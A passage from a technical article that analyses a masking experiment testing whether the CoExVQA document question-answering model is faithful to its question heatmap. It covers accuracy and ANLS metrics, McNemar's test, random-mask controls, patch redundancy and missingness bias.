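| Overlap | 90% | 0.2565 | −0.0787 | 0.3456 |
| Overlap | 100% | 0.1748 | −0.1604 | 0.2544 |
| Remaining | 10% | 0.3403 | +0.0051 | 0.4363 |
| Remaining | 50% | 0.3434 | +0.0082 | 0.4513 |
| Remaining | 90% | 0.3560 | +0.0208 | 0.4546 |
| Remaining | 100% | 0.3566 | +0.0214 | 0.4565 |

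With all the overlap patches masked, accuracy fell to 0.1748, a drop of 0.1604, and ANLS fell to 0.2544, a drop of 0.1784. The paper's text mistakenly gives the final scores as the sizes of the drops, but its relative losses, 48% for accuracy and 41% for ANLS, are correct.

The unmasked scores match those for the 4,955 validation questions mentioned above. If the masked runs used the same questions, the model answered about 1,661 correctly without a mask and 866 with all the overlap patches and their embeddings masked. Masking the remaining patches and their embeddings instead raised the unmasked total to 1,767, a net gain of 106. Many more answers may have changed, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out in the total.

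Masking the overlap patches reduced accuracy only slightly until most of them were masked. At a masking probability of 50%, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both tables. When the embeddings were masked too, about half of the total loss occurred between 90% and 100%. The model could evidently find many of the answers from a few unmasked overlap patches. This is consistent with the earlier calculation in which any one of several patches provides the evidence, and with neighbouring patches carrying some of the same information.

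At 10%, masking the embeddings as well as the scores did less harm than masking the scores alone (−0.0026 against −0.0095), and ANLS rose slightly. The masks at this level are random, so differences of this size may depend on which patches were masked.

Accuracy rose only when the team masked the embeddings of the remaining patches. Setting those patches' heatmap scores to zero lowered accuracy to 0.3231, while zeroing their embeddings as well raised it to 0.3566. The change to the heatmap alone therefore did not cause the gain. The gain also grew with every increase in the dose.

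### The team's conclusions

Indrehus and colleagues had predicted that masking the overlap patches would progressively lower the scores if the model was faithful to its heatmap. They also regarded the remaining patches as unimportant for the task, and masked them to test the model's robustness. They drew three conclusions from the results:

- The model "is faithful to the question heatmap".
- To make accurate predictions, it depends on the heatmap overlapping with the retriever map.
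- The heatmap and the model's predictions are both "robust to removal of unimportant features".

They conclude from the results as a whole that the model has learned to separate question-relevant regions from irrelevant ones. They see the rise in accuracy as further support, since masking the remaining patches should have lowered the scores if the model had not learned this separation. They also think the steady improvement from dose to dose confirms that the model correctly identifies these patches as uninformative.

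They acknowledge that the gate does not block information completely, so the fall in accuracy might reflect information leaking past the heatmap. They consider the graded doses enough to rule this out, because masking the overlap patches reduced accuracy sharply, while masking the remaining patches had little effect even at 90%.

The third conclusion combines two different results. When only the heatmap scores were masked, accuracy hardly changed, so the model was robust in the usual sense. When the embeddings were masked too, accuracy rose by 6% of its original value, which means that the remaining patches had been affecting the answers.

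### What the masking could change

If a masked patch has a heatmap score of zero, the gate turns its embedding E into E ⊙ (1 + γ(0)) + β(0). The networks γ and β have learned their outputs for a score of zero, and nothing forces those outputs to delete the patch. A score of zero therefore marks the patch as irrelevant without necessarily removing it.

Suppose one feature of a patch embedding has the value 2.0. For a score of 1, the gate has learned a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 0.1, and for a score of 0, a scale of −0.6 and a shift of −0.2. With these invented numbers, the answer projector receives:

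| Treatment of the patch | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, score of 1 | 2.0 × (1 + 0.5) + 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Score set to zero | 2.0 × (1 − 0.6) − 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Score and embedding set to zero | 0 × (1 − 0.6) − 0.2 | −0.2 |

Masking only the score weakens the feature but leaves some of its content. Setting the embedding to zero as well removes the patch's content but leaves the shift β(0), which is the same for every masked patch. The answer projector still processes the masked patches together with the others, so they can influence the answer box.

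The other gates the team tried have the same property. Two leave the embedding unchanged when the score is zero, and one multiplies it by a learned factor that starts at 0.9.

As with any masking of embeddings, the unmasked neighbours may also still carry information about the masked patch.

After the gate, the mask can affect the answer only by moving or resizing the answer box, because the decoder reads a crop of the original page, where every masked patch is still legible. The team used deterministic decoding, so the same box always produces the same answer, and every answer flip in the experiment must come from a change in the box.

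If the test masks the patches of the invoice's total line, the answer projector might still place the box there, guided by the neighbouring patches. The decoder would then read the sum from the same patches that the test had masked. The box might instead move to the payment slip, where the decoder would find the same sum. In both cases the answer would stay correct, so accuracy would not change. The model would be likely to give a wrong answer only if the box moved somewhere else, such as the list of items.

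In one example from the unmasked model, a misplaced box cut off the top of a handwritten signature, but the decoder still read "Chris" correctly. In another, the model was asked for the total of a bill, but the box contained no readable text, and the decoder answered "$1,000.00" instead of 262.05. A small shift of the box may therefore leave the answer unchanged, while a large one can lead to an answer that appears nowhere on the page.

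Indrehus and colleagues write that the heatmap-only results show the decoder "actively relies on the heatmap's spatial signal". More precisely, the answer projector relies on the heatmap, and the decoder depends on it only through the choice of crop. The published results include accuracy and ANLS for each masked run, but not the position or size of the boxes. They therefore don't show how often the box moved away from the answer, or whether masking the remaining patches moved it closer.

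The masking also cannot test how the decoder chooses an answer within the crop. The average box is almost 20 times as large as the answer, so it often contains other words or numbers. In one example, the model found the right place for a question about the cost of publications in 1987, but the decoder wrote "10,646" instead of "10,596". Changing the heatmap's scores could have corrected this error only by changing the crop.

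## What do accuracy and ANLS record, and what do they miss?

Indrehus and colleagues scored every run of their masking test by accuracy and ANLS. Both metrics compare the model's answer with a reference answer written by the dataset's creators.

### How the scores work

Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model gives exactly the reference answer. Some questions have several reference answers, because Mathew and colleagues encouraged their annotators to add alternatives, and a match with any of them is enough. With N questions, oᵢ as the model's answer to question i and aᵢⱼ as the j-th reference answer to it, the formula is:

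accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ [oᵢ = aᵢⱼ]

The bracket is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Capitalization usually doesn't matter because the standard procedure, described in *InfographicVQA* (2021), first converts both answers to lower case.

Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, introduced ANLS because a model can find the right text and still misread a character or two. The score uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer string, as *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) spells out, gives the normalised distance NL, which lies between 0 and 1. Then:

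ANLS = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ s(aᵢⱼ, oᵢ)

where s = 1 − NL if NL is below 0.5, and s = 0 otherwise.

The threshold exists because an answer with half its characters wrong is probably a different piece of text rather than a misreading of the right one. Researchers still use the same definition and threshold, for example in *DocIntent* (2026).

When a version of CoExVQA with smaller answer boxes misread "10,596" as "10,646", it got two of the six characters wrong. NL is therefore 2/6, and the answer scores 0.67 on ANLS but 0 on accuracy. For a misspelled name, 0.67 might be fair, since a reader could still recognise the person. But a figure with two wrong digits is useless to an accountant.

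ANLS can score a wrong answer higher than a right one. *Where is this coming from?* (Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which age group uses social media most, with the reference answer "18-29 year olds". ANLS gives the wrong answer "18-24 year olds" 0.93 but the right answer "18-29 group" only 0.53.

The paper that proposes SMuDGE, an alternative score, mainly criticizes ANLS for ignoring whether an answer is grounded, meaning that it can be found on the page. A number the model invented may score higher than one it read from the wrong row of the right table. One part of SMuDGE compares the answers by type, so that a number has to match exactly, apart from differences of scale such as thousands or millions. The other part looks for the model's answer on the page and gives more credit the closer it is to the reference answer. Human judges sided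 with SMuDGE in most of the 180 cases where it and ANLS disagreed about which of two answers was better.

A grounded answer can still come with an unfaithful heatmap. The invoice from the earlier examples contains 1,240.00 twice, so finding the model's answer on the page does not show which copy the model used.

### What the two scores show together

Without masking, CoExVQA had an accuracy of 0.3352 and an ANLS of 0.4328. ANLS is higher because it gives partial credit for near misses. Of the 4,955 questions, 2,354 had an ANLS above 0. The model answered about 1,661 of these exactly right, and the other 693 or so had an average ANLS of about 0.70.

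Masking the remaining patches and their embeddings raised accuracy by 0.0214, or 106 questions. If these had all been near misses that became exact, each would have added about 0.30 to the ANLS total, and ANLS would have risen by only 0.006. It rose by 0.0237. Many of the improved answers had therefore probably scored 0 before, so the mask did more than correct misread characters.

The pattern changes between masking probabilities of 50% and 100%, where accuracy rose by another 65 correct answers but the ANLS total rose by only about 26 points. This would happen if near misses became exact matches, although the 50% result also depends on which patches the random mask hit.

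### The model's own answer

The main limit of accuracy and ANLS is that they measure whether the model is right, whereas a faithful heatmap has to show what the model used for its answer, right or wrong. This is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg want human labels kept out of faithfulness tests, because an explanation method should work for incorrect predictions as well as correct ones.

Suppose the reference answer to a question about the invoice is 1,240.00. The table shows how different changes in the model's answer under a mask affect the scores. Any change in the answer counts as an answer flip.

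| Answer without mask | Answer with mask | Change in accuracy | Change in ANLS | Answer flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,240.00 | 1,240.00 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1,240.00 | 985.50 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| 985.50 | 1,240.00 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| 985.50 | 15 March | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 985.50 | 1,040.00 | 0 | +0.875 | Yes |

In the fourth row, the model answers with the price of one item, but with that item masked it answers with a date. This change would be good evidence that the heatmap is faithful if the heatmap had marked that item, yet neither score changes. In the last row, ANLS rises sharply although the model has only replaced one wrong sum with another.

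Such cases could be common in the CoExVQA experiment, because the model answered about 3,294 of the 4,955 questions wrongly or inexactly before any masking. On these questions, accuracy changes only if the new answer is exactly right.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

The second and third rows of the table cancel each other if they occur on two different questions. Accuracy shows only the difference between the number of questions gained (wrong before, right with the mask) and the number lost (right before, wrong with the mask):

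change in accuracy = (gained − lost) / N

The net gain of 106 questions could be 150 gained and 44 lost, or 800 gained and 694 lost. Indrehus and colleagues published only the totals, which would be the same in both cases.

Research on compressed language models shows that totals such as accuracy can barely change even when many individual answers do. Compression reduces the computing resources a model needs, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, and developers check the compressed model by comparing its accuracy with the original's. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that accuracy typically changed by no more than 2% while 5% or more of the answers switched between right and wrong. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 such comparisons and found that the typical share of questions that switched was about five times the typical change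 in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17.17% from wrong to right.

Masking patches is a different intervention, so the ratio of five may not apply to it. If it did, the CoExVQA experiment would have about 530 switches, with 318 questions gained and 212 lost.

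### Could the gain be chance?

McNemar's test, from 1947, checks whether a difference like this could be due to the choice of questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a version of it to detect whether compression has made a model worse. The test considers only the questions that switched, because the others say nothing about which run was better. If the mask made no difference to accuracy overall, each switch would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. The test therefore compares the net gain with its expected random variation:

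z = (gained − lost) / √(gained + lost)

By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as statistically significant, since chance alone would produce such a value less than 5% of the time. For the gain of 106 questions, the results are:

| Gained | Lost | z | Share of the 1,661 right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 44 | 7.6 | 3% |
| 318 | 212 | 4.6 | 13% |
| 800 | 694 | 2.7 | 42% |

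The gain is significant in all three cases. Even if the right answers in the two runs were completely unrelated, about 2,240 questions would switch and z would still be 2.2. An analyst who compares the two accuracies using their separate error bars implicitly assumes that the right answers are unrelated. Kübler and colleagues warn that this method overstates the uncertainty, because both runs use the same questions and usually agree on most of them.

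The missing counts matter more for interpreting the gain. If 44 questions were lost, the model kept nearly all its right answers without the masked patches, and masking mostly corrected errors. If 694 were lost, the model needed those patches, directly or indirectly, for 42% of its right answers, so it would be hard to call them unimportant even though accuracy rose by the same amount.

The counts would also help determine whether the smaller changes are significant. When the team masked only the heatmap scores of all the remaining patches, accuracy fell by 0.0121, or 60 questions. This drop is significant only if fewer than about 940 questions switched between right and wrong. The gain of 25 questions from masking 10% of the remaining patches and their embeddings is significant only if fewer than about 160 switched.

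These calculations treat the questions as independent, but they are not. According to Mathew and colleagues, the validation part of DocVQA has 5,349 questions on 1,286 pages, or about four per page. A faint scan or an unusual layout can affect all the questions on a page. In the extreme case where all the questions on a page always switch together, z would be about half as large. It would drop to 1.3, which is not significant, for 800 gained and 694 lost, but would still be 3.7 for 150 gained and 44 lost. An analyst who has the answers to each question could avoid this problem by treating each page as one unit.

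The fall after masking the overlap patches and their embeddings is much more certain. The net loss was 795 questions, so z would be at least 15 in absolute value regardless of how many questions were gained and lost. Allowing for questions that share a page would not change the conclusion.

The test covers only the 4,955 questions whose answers the text-recognition software could find on the page. The software failed on the other 394, often because the scan was poor or the text unreadable, so the results may not apply to such pages.

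### Other sources of variation

McNemar's test estimates how much the result might change with other questions of the same kind, but not with another random mask or another trained model.

At masking probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, the scores depend partly on which patches are randomly masked, but Indrehus and colleagues give only one result per setting, without a range. This randomness doesn't affect the largest fall or the largest gain, because both come from runs that masked every patch in the chosen set.

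Training also involves chance, for example in the starting values of the added components and the order of the training examples. The team used the same random seed, the number that determines these choices, in all their runs. A model trained with another seed might produce different heatmaps and respond differently to the mask. The test covers only one trained model, however many questions it includes.

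Singh shows that a single random choice can change which of two compression methods scores higher. Each method used a small sample of text to adjust the compressed model, and drawing a new sample reversed their order in five of eight comparisons. The differences between the methods were small, so a fall as large as the one from masking the overlap patches is unlikely to reverse in this way. Only further training runs could show whether the gain of 0.0214 would recur.

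### Questions that can only improve

Before masking, 2,601 of the 4,955 questions had an ANLS of 0, so their scores could only stay the same or rise. Some of these answers partly resembled the reference answer, but the threshold turns every similarity of 0.5 or less into 0.

This floor applies to single questions, unlike the earlier floor, which was the accuracy a model reaches without the image. ANLS can therefore fall only on the other 2,354 questions, and accuracy only on the 1,661 that the model answered exactly right. As a result, the test reveals little about the heatmaps on questions the model got wrong. A gain can come from any question without a full score. If no right answers were lost, correcting about 4% of the 2,601 zero-scoring answers would gain 106 questions.

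Splitting the results by whether the model was right before masking can also mislead. Masking can only lower accuracy on the questions the model first got right, and can only raise it on the rest. Accuracy on the second group would rise even if the mask changed answers at random and a few happened to become correct.

### Absolute and relative changes

A fall in accuracy, in percentage points, measures how many questions are affected. Dividing it by the original accuracy gives the proportion of its performance the model has lost. Masking the overlap patches and their embeddings lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, which is 48% of its original value. The same fall would be only 18% for a model that starts at 89%.

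The choice between absolute and relative drops can change which score seems more sensitive. In this run, ANLS fell more than accuracy in absolute terms (0.178 against 0.160) but less in relative terms (41% against 48%), because ANLS started higher.

The gain of 106 questions can be reported as 2.1% of all questions, 6.4% of the answers that were right at first, or 3.2% of those that were not. All three are correct, but a comparison between models needs to use the same one throughout.

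### Answer flips and log-probability

Counting answer flips requires no reference answers, because each masked answer is compared with the model's own unmasked answer. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which tests small compressed models, uses this comparison and treats accuracy as the weaker signal, since a model can change 3% of its answers and keep the same accuracy if the gains and losses cancel out. In the CoExVQA experiment, a flip count would cover all 4,955 questions, including those that the model got wrong. The 106 additional right answers mean there were at least 106 flips, but the total could be far higher.

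Some answers change even when no patch is masked. Kübler and colleagues note that tiny rounding errors can make the same language model give different answers on different hardware, or when it processes a question in a batch with different questions. *Sirius-Tiamat* therefore reruns the unmodified model under slightly different conditions and counts how many answers change. A masking test can do the same by comparing two unmasked runs.

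A flip count also doesn't measure how much the output changes. An answer that changes from "Smith" to "Smyth" counts as much as one that changes from "Smith" to "Johnson", and a large drop in confidence doesn't count if the answer stays the same.

The log-probability of the original answer is more sensitive. The analyst takes the answer from the unmasked run and measures how probable the model finds that same answer with the mask:

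change = log p(original answer, with mask) − log p(original answer, without mask)

When the decoder writes an answer in several pieces, p is the product of their probabilities, each calculated given the pieces before it. Suppose an answer has three pieces, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 without the mask and 0.60, 0.50 and 0.90 with it. The mask lowers p from 0.68 to 0.27, and its natural logarithm falls by 0.93. The model may still write the same answer, because each piece can remain the most probable choice. Accuracy, ANLS and the flip count would then stay the same.

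Comprehensiveness and sufficiency follow the same principle but use probabilities instead of log probabilities. Liu and colleagues list them separately from performance-based measures.

The log-probability of a long answer tends to change more because the answer has more pieces, so an analyst may want to divide the change by the number of pieces. In CoExVQA, the log-probability would also change when the answer box shifts slightly but the answer stays the same. This change would not show whether the new box was better placed, which requires comparing the boxes.

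## Does a fall in accuracy show that the model relies on the masked patches?

When Indrehus and colleagues masked all the overlap patches and their embeddings, CoExVQA's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 17.5%. They concluded that the model is faithful to its heatmap. This conclusion assumes that the fall shows reliance on the masked patches and that this reliance shows the heatmap is good, but either assumption can be wrong. Accuracy might have fallen after any mask of that size, or any mask that hid as much text. Even if the model needed those patches, this supports the heatmap only to the extent that the heatmap determined which patches the team masked.

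### Random masks of equal area

An equal-area random control masks as many patches as the test does, but chooses them at random. If the test lowers accuracy much more than the control does, the difference comes from which patches it masked.

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, ran a control of this kind on their model, DLR. The model breaks a question about an image into smaller claims to check. For each claim, an added component called the visual grounder attends to the image and passes the relevant visual information to the language model. The team used the grounder's attention as a heatmap and tested it on V* Bench, whose questions ask about fine details and the relative positions of objects:

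| Image regions masked | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | – |
| Random, same number | 77.7% | −6.1 |
| Most attended | 36.5% | −47.3 |

A mask of this size lowers accuracy by about 6 points wherever it falls, so the other 41 of the 47 points depend on which regions are masked. This is strong evidence that DLR needs something in the regions its grounder attends to. Zhu and colleagues don't state what share of the image they masked, what they filled it with or how many random masks they tried, so the result is hard to compare with other tests.

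How much a random mask lowers accuracy also depends on the task. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, asked models to name the objects in photographs and to draw boxes around them. They masked patches by replacing their embeddings with an average embedding from other images. For InternVL-3.5, masking a random 48% of the embeddings lowered the naming score by 1.6 points and the box score by 13.6. For LLaVA-7B, masking the 8% of embeddings that covered the object cut the box score from 35.3% to 5.9%, while masking a random 8% left it at 35.1%. A control therefore has to use the same model and task as the test. Results from photographs can't replace a control on document pages, where the answer may be a few small characters.

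A single random choice may not be enough. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied this problem with attention heads, the parallel units that compute a transformer's attention weights. They took sets of 100 heads that attend to relevant parts of an image and redirected their attention, either to the part with the correct answer or to a part with a wrong one. The score was the resulting difference in the probability of the correct answer. Random sets of heads from the same layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with one random set could have made the selected heads look either excellent or useless. Their solution is to rank the selected set among many random ones:

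p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

Here R is the number of random sets and b is the number of them that score at least as high as the selected set. The lowest possible p is 0.5 with one random set and 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20, which is just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Tests that mask patches are less affected by this problem if they draw a new random mask for each image, because lucky and unlucky draws then largely average out over many questions.

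The control mask also has to cover the same area as the test mask. In *VAUQ*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) used how much masking raised a model's uncertainty to help predict whether its answer was correct. On LLaVA-1.5, the prediction scored 77.8 with the most attended patches masked and 73.3 with a random mask, where 50 is chance. But they don't say that the two masks covered equal areas, so a difference in area may explain part of the gap.

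### Area and text in the document experiment

The CoExVQA experiment had no equal-area random control, and even the area of the mask is uncertain because the setting "top-k=0.70" is ambiguous. If it means the top 70% of each map, the two selections must share at least 70% + 70% − 100% = 40% of the page, and two unrelated maps would share 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The full mask would then have removed between 40% and 70% of the page, so some loss of accuracy would not be surprising.

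The partial masks give a rough idea of what the missing control would have shown. Masking a random half of the page is the same as masking each patch in both sets with a probability of 50%. When Indrehus and colleagues masked each set separately in this way, including the embeddings, accuracy fell by 0.7 points for the overlap patches and rose by 0.8 points for the remaining patches. If the two effects are additive, masking a random half of the page would have left accuracy almost unchanged. The full overlap mask lowered it by 16 points, so the size of the masked area alone probably doesn't explain the fall.

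If "top-k=0.70" instead means the top 30% of each map, the size of the masked area is even less likely to explain the difference. The overlap patches would be by far the smaller set, yet masking them reduced accuracy far more.

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) point out in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* that the positions of greyed-out pixels can carry information about the answer, so the scattered shape of random masks can itself affect accuracy. Masks from other pages are one control that keeps the shape realistic.

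The amount of text under the mask is harder to rule out as an explanation. Since the team suppressed blank areas and margins in the retriever map, the patches outside the overlap probably include most of the blank paper. Indrehus and colleagues describe the masked overlap patches as those that "overlay the main content of the page". Masking that content would make it hard to answer almost any question, whether or not the heatmap depended on the question.

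Suppose 250 of a page's 512 patches contain text, and the masked overlap consists of 200 patches with text and 30 without. A random mask of 230 patches would cover the same area but only about 112 patches with text, little more than half as many. A control matched for both area and text would mask 200 of the 250 patches with text, chosen at random, plus 30 blank ones. But this would hide 80% of the text, usually including most of what the model needed, so accuracy might fall nearly as much as in the test even if the heatmap were excellent. A smaller mask would better distinguish a heatmap that marks the relevant line from one that marks all the text.

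### Why masking half the patches cost so little

If the team had stopped at a masking probability of 50%, where accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, they might have concluded that the model barely used the overlap patches.

This small fall is probably due to redundancy, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches. If the label "Total due" spans three patches, each of the three embeddings may contain enough information to recognise the label, so masking one or two of them removes little information.

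Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found signs of such redundancy in LLaVA 1.5. They asked questions such as "What is on the bed?" and masked the embeddings at the object's location, about 13 of 576. This made 33% of the previously correct answers wrong. Masking the adjacent embeddings as well, about 33 in total, raised the figure to 87%. The wider mask also removed some of the object's surroundings, so redundancy may not explain the whole increase, but random masks of similar size made fewer answers wrong.

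The more recent experiments by Schaumlöffel and colleagues show how misleading an incomplete mask can be. Masking an object's interior but leaving its outer ring of patches lowered LLaVA-7B's naming score by 2.8 points, whereas masking the whole object lowered it by 38.7. InternVL-3.5 receives each image as a small overview and as a set of enlarged tiles. Masking the object only in the tiles lowered its score by 6.6 points, and masking it only in the overview lowered it by 9.5. Masking it in both lowered the score by 50.1. The team considers the two views complementary rather than redundant, but either way, masking the object in only one of them would suggest that it hardly matters.

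The CoExVQA results allow a rough estimate of the redundancy. Assume that each answer lost under the full mask depended on k overlap patches, any one of which was enough. A mask with probability p removes all k of them with probability pᵏ:

- At 50%, the fall was 4.5% of the full fall. Since 0.5ᵏ = 0.045, k is about 4.5.
- At 90%, the fall was 49% of the full fall. Since 0.9ᵏ = 0.49, k is about 6.8.

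The model therefore behaved roughly as if any one of five to seven patches was enough to find the answer. The true number surely varies by question, and neighbouring patches are not perfect substitutes. But the estimate explains why the curve is nearly flat at first and steep at the end.

### The answers that survived

With all the overlap patches and their embeddings masked, CoExVQA still answered 866 questions correctly, just over half as many as without masking. Some of these answers may have been in the remaining patches, whose embeddings may also have contained information from their masked neighbours. The answer projector also receives the question separately from the page. A question about a letter's date or a document's title suggests where the answer is even without visual evidence, and once the answer box is in the right place, the decoder can read the unmasked text there.

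The team could have masked all 512 embeddings and let the decoder read whatever crop resulted. The accuracy in that run would show how many answers need no evidence from the embeddings, and would be the floor of this test. If the floor were 0%, the full overlap mask would have left 52% of the embeddings' contribution to accuracy. If it were 10%, the mask would have left (17.5 − 10) / (33.5 − 10), or 32%, and the same fall in accuracy would indicate much heavier reliance on the overlap patches.

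The answers that survived masking do not show that the model ignored the overlap patches on those questions, because a masking test measures only whether the model can answer without them. The model may have used the patches when they were visible and found the answer another way when they were masked, as it could by reading the second copy of the sum on the invoice.

The size of a fall also depends on which output the analyst measures. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, used photographs of two objects and masked the embeddings of one, about 4% of the image. Qwen2.5-VL's score for drawing a box around that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%. Its accuracy in saying how the two objects were positioned, for example whether one was behind the other, fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Random masks of the same size lowered each score by less than one point. To an analyst who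 measured only the second task, the object's patches would seem almost irrelevant, although the model clearly needed them for the first.

CoExVQA first predicts a box for the answer's location and then produces the answer, but accuracy measures only the second step. Masking may have worsened many boxes without making the answers wrong, so the fall in accuracy may understate how much the model relies on the masked patches to locate answers.

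### The influence of the retriever map

Overlap patches had to rank high in both the heatmap and the retriever map, so masking them does not test the heatmap alone. Such a test would mask every patch that ranks high in the heatmap. The published test instead counted patches that rank high in the heatmap but low in the retriever map among the supposedly unimportant remaining patches. If the heatmap wrongly marked many of these as important, the fall in accuracy from masking the overlap patches would not reveal it.

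If a heatmap marked the entire page as relevant, the overlap patches would be exactly those that rank high in the retriever map, and the test would measure how well the retriever map finds the patches the model needs. CoExVQA's heatmap is more selective, but training makes it more like the retriever map, which seems to separate print from blank paper better than it separates relevant text from irrelevant text. A heatmap that had learned only to mark print could produce a similar fall in accuracy.

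The team's preliminary experiment without the decoder suggests that the model could have learned to find answers without the retriever map. Indrehus and colleagues trained FiLM and three other gates, each once without the map as a target and four times with it, at increasing weights. They measured how much of the answer area the predicted boxes covered:

| Gate | Coverage without the retriever map | Coverage with it |
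|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 14.4% | 14.3% to 15.6% |
| Spatial attention | 14.4% | 14.1% to 14.9% |
| Linear | 14.1% | 11.1% to 12.8% |
| Residual | 11.8% | 13.2% to 14.7% |

Only the residual gate did better with the retriever map at every weight, and the linear gate always did worse. The two FiLM runs that used the map but started with the same box as the run without it had coverage of 14.3% and 15.1%. With one run per setting, differences this small could be due to chance.

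The gate comparison suggests that the model's dependence on the overlap between the two maps comes from how the team trained it, and that finding answers does not require the overlap. This does not refute the team's conclusion that the model depends on the overlap, because a model can come to depend on something it could have learned to do without. However, all the coverage figures are far below the final model's 37%, so the retriever map might matter more in full training.

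### The reply on leakage

Indrehus and colleagues answer the objection that information leaks past the heatmap by pointing to the non-linear fall in accuracy across the graded doses and the asymmetry between the overlap patches and the remaining patches. The asymmetry is good evidence against general damage, because if any large mask disrupted the model, masking the remaining patches should also have lowered accuracy considerably. But it does not rule out leakage, where a patch's content influences the answer even though its heatmap score is zero. Comparing the runs that masked only the scores with those that also masked the embeddings can reveal leakage.

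Setting only the scores of the overlap patches to zero lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, a third of the full 16.0-point fall. The other two thirds appeared only when the patches' content was removed. The model was therefore still using much of that content when the scores were zero, even though the altered heatmap marked the patches as irrelevant. The non-linear curve is not evidence against this, because redundancy alone could produce it.

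The larger fall shows that this trained model needs information from the overlap patches to locate the answers to many questions. The fall is too large to be chance and probably too large to be an effect of area alone. The smaller fall, a net 267 answers, is more direct evidence about the heatmap because only the scores changed. It shows that the scores influence where the model looks for the answer. Neither result shows that the heatmap distinguishes text relevant to a question from other text on the page, and both could be partly due to the zeros themselves if such values were rare in training.

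## Can the mask itself cause the change?

Masking replaces a patch's content with something else, such as a black square or a vector of zeros. A trained model is dependable only on inputs that resemble its training examples, and few models are trained on images with many black squares. Its output may therefore change because of the replacement rather than the loss of the patch's content. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary masking tests sometimes scored completely random heatmaps higher than ones that matched the known evidence.

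Missingness bias is a change in the model's output caused by how a patch is blanked rather than by the loss of its content. It usually lowers accuracy, but it can raise it if the replacement happens to push the model towards the right answer.

### Flatworms and crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured this bias on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels in three orders: at random, most eye-catching first and least eye-catching first. They compared two classifiers of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so they blacked out the removed squares. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which can process any number of patches, so they left the removed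 squares out before the first attention layer, a method known as token dropping.

With half of each photograph blacked out, many of ResNet-50's predictions fell into a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while ViT-S's predictions stayed spread across the classes. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. ViT-S labelled the same photograph "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, most of ResNet-50's changed predictions were unrelated to what was still visible.

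ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were masked first, so lost image content cannot explain most of the changes. The black squares themselves probably pushed the predictions toward classes they resemble, such as crossword puzzles.

The bias can make a masking test useless. Jain and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S. For each, they masked the top-ranked squares of four heatmaps: the network's own, one from a copy trained with another random seed, one from the other type of network, and a random one. On ResNet-50, masking changed the predictions at about the same rate with all four, so the test could not distinguish the network's own heatmap from a random one. On ViT-S, masking with the network's own heatmap changed the predictions fastest, followed by masking with its copy's.

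The main comparison varied both the type of network and the way of removing squares. In a further run, Jain and colleagues blacked out squares for ViT-S as well. ViT-S still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as it did with token dropping. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself, not from how the squares are removed.

### Models that read text

CoExVQA is built on Pix2Struct, which has a transformer encoder, so these results are partly reassuring. But a document model writes out a string instead of picking from a fixed list of labels, as a photograph classifier does, and a small change to a page can turn one valid string into another. Indrehus and colleagues suspect that a 7 cut off at the edge of a small answer box may look like a 1. A mask that covers part of a number could likewise make the model read the wrong number instead of failing to read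 one.

White fill produces an image that is more familiar to the model, but the model then answers a question about a different document. White gaps are common on a page, so an invoice with its total line whited out looks like a normal invoice that has no total line.

The experiment in which Indrehus and colleagues supplied the true answer box gives some evidence of missingness bias on documents, because they trained the model both with a fixed encoder and with an encoder that could adapt. The accuracies were:

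| What the decoder could use | Only the decoder trained | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|
| Crop of the answer box | 64% | 78% |
| Whole page, blanked outside the box | 12% | 28% |
| Original embeddings, attention blocked outside the box | 9% | 16% |

The blanked pages had the same visible content in both columns. Training the encoder on them more than doubled accuracy, whereas accuracy on crops rose by only a fifth. Blanked pages were therefore probably difficult partly because they were unfamiliar. The evidence is indirect, because training the whole network may also have helped in other ways, and a score of 12% leaves more room for improvement than one of 64%.

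### What each fill removes and adds

No fill removes a patch and does nothing else. On a document page, the common choices differ as follows:

| Fill | What it removes | What it adds or leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Black | The patch's pixels | Dark shapes with hard edges, like redactions |
| Mean colour | The patch's pixels | Flat shapes, close to blank paper on a mostly white page |
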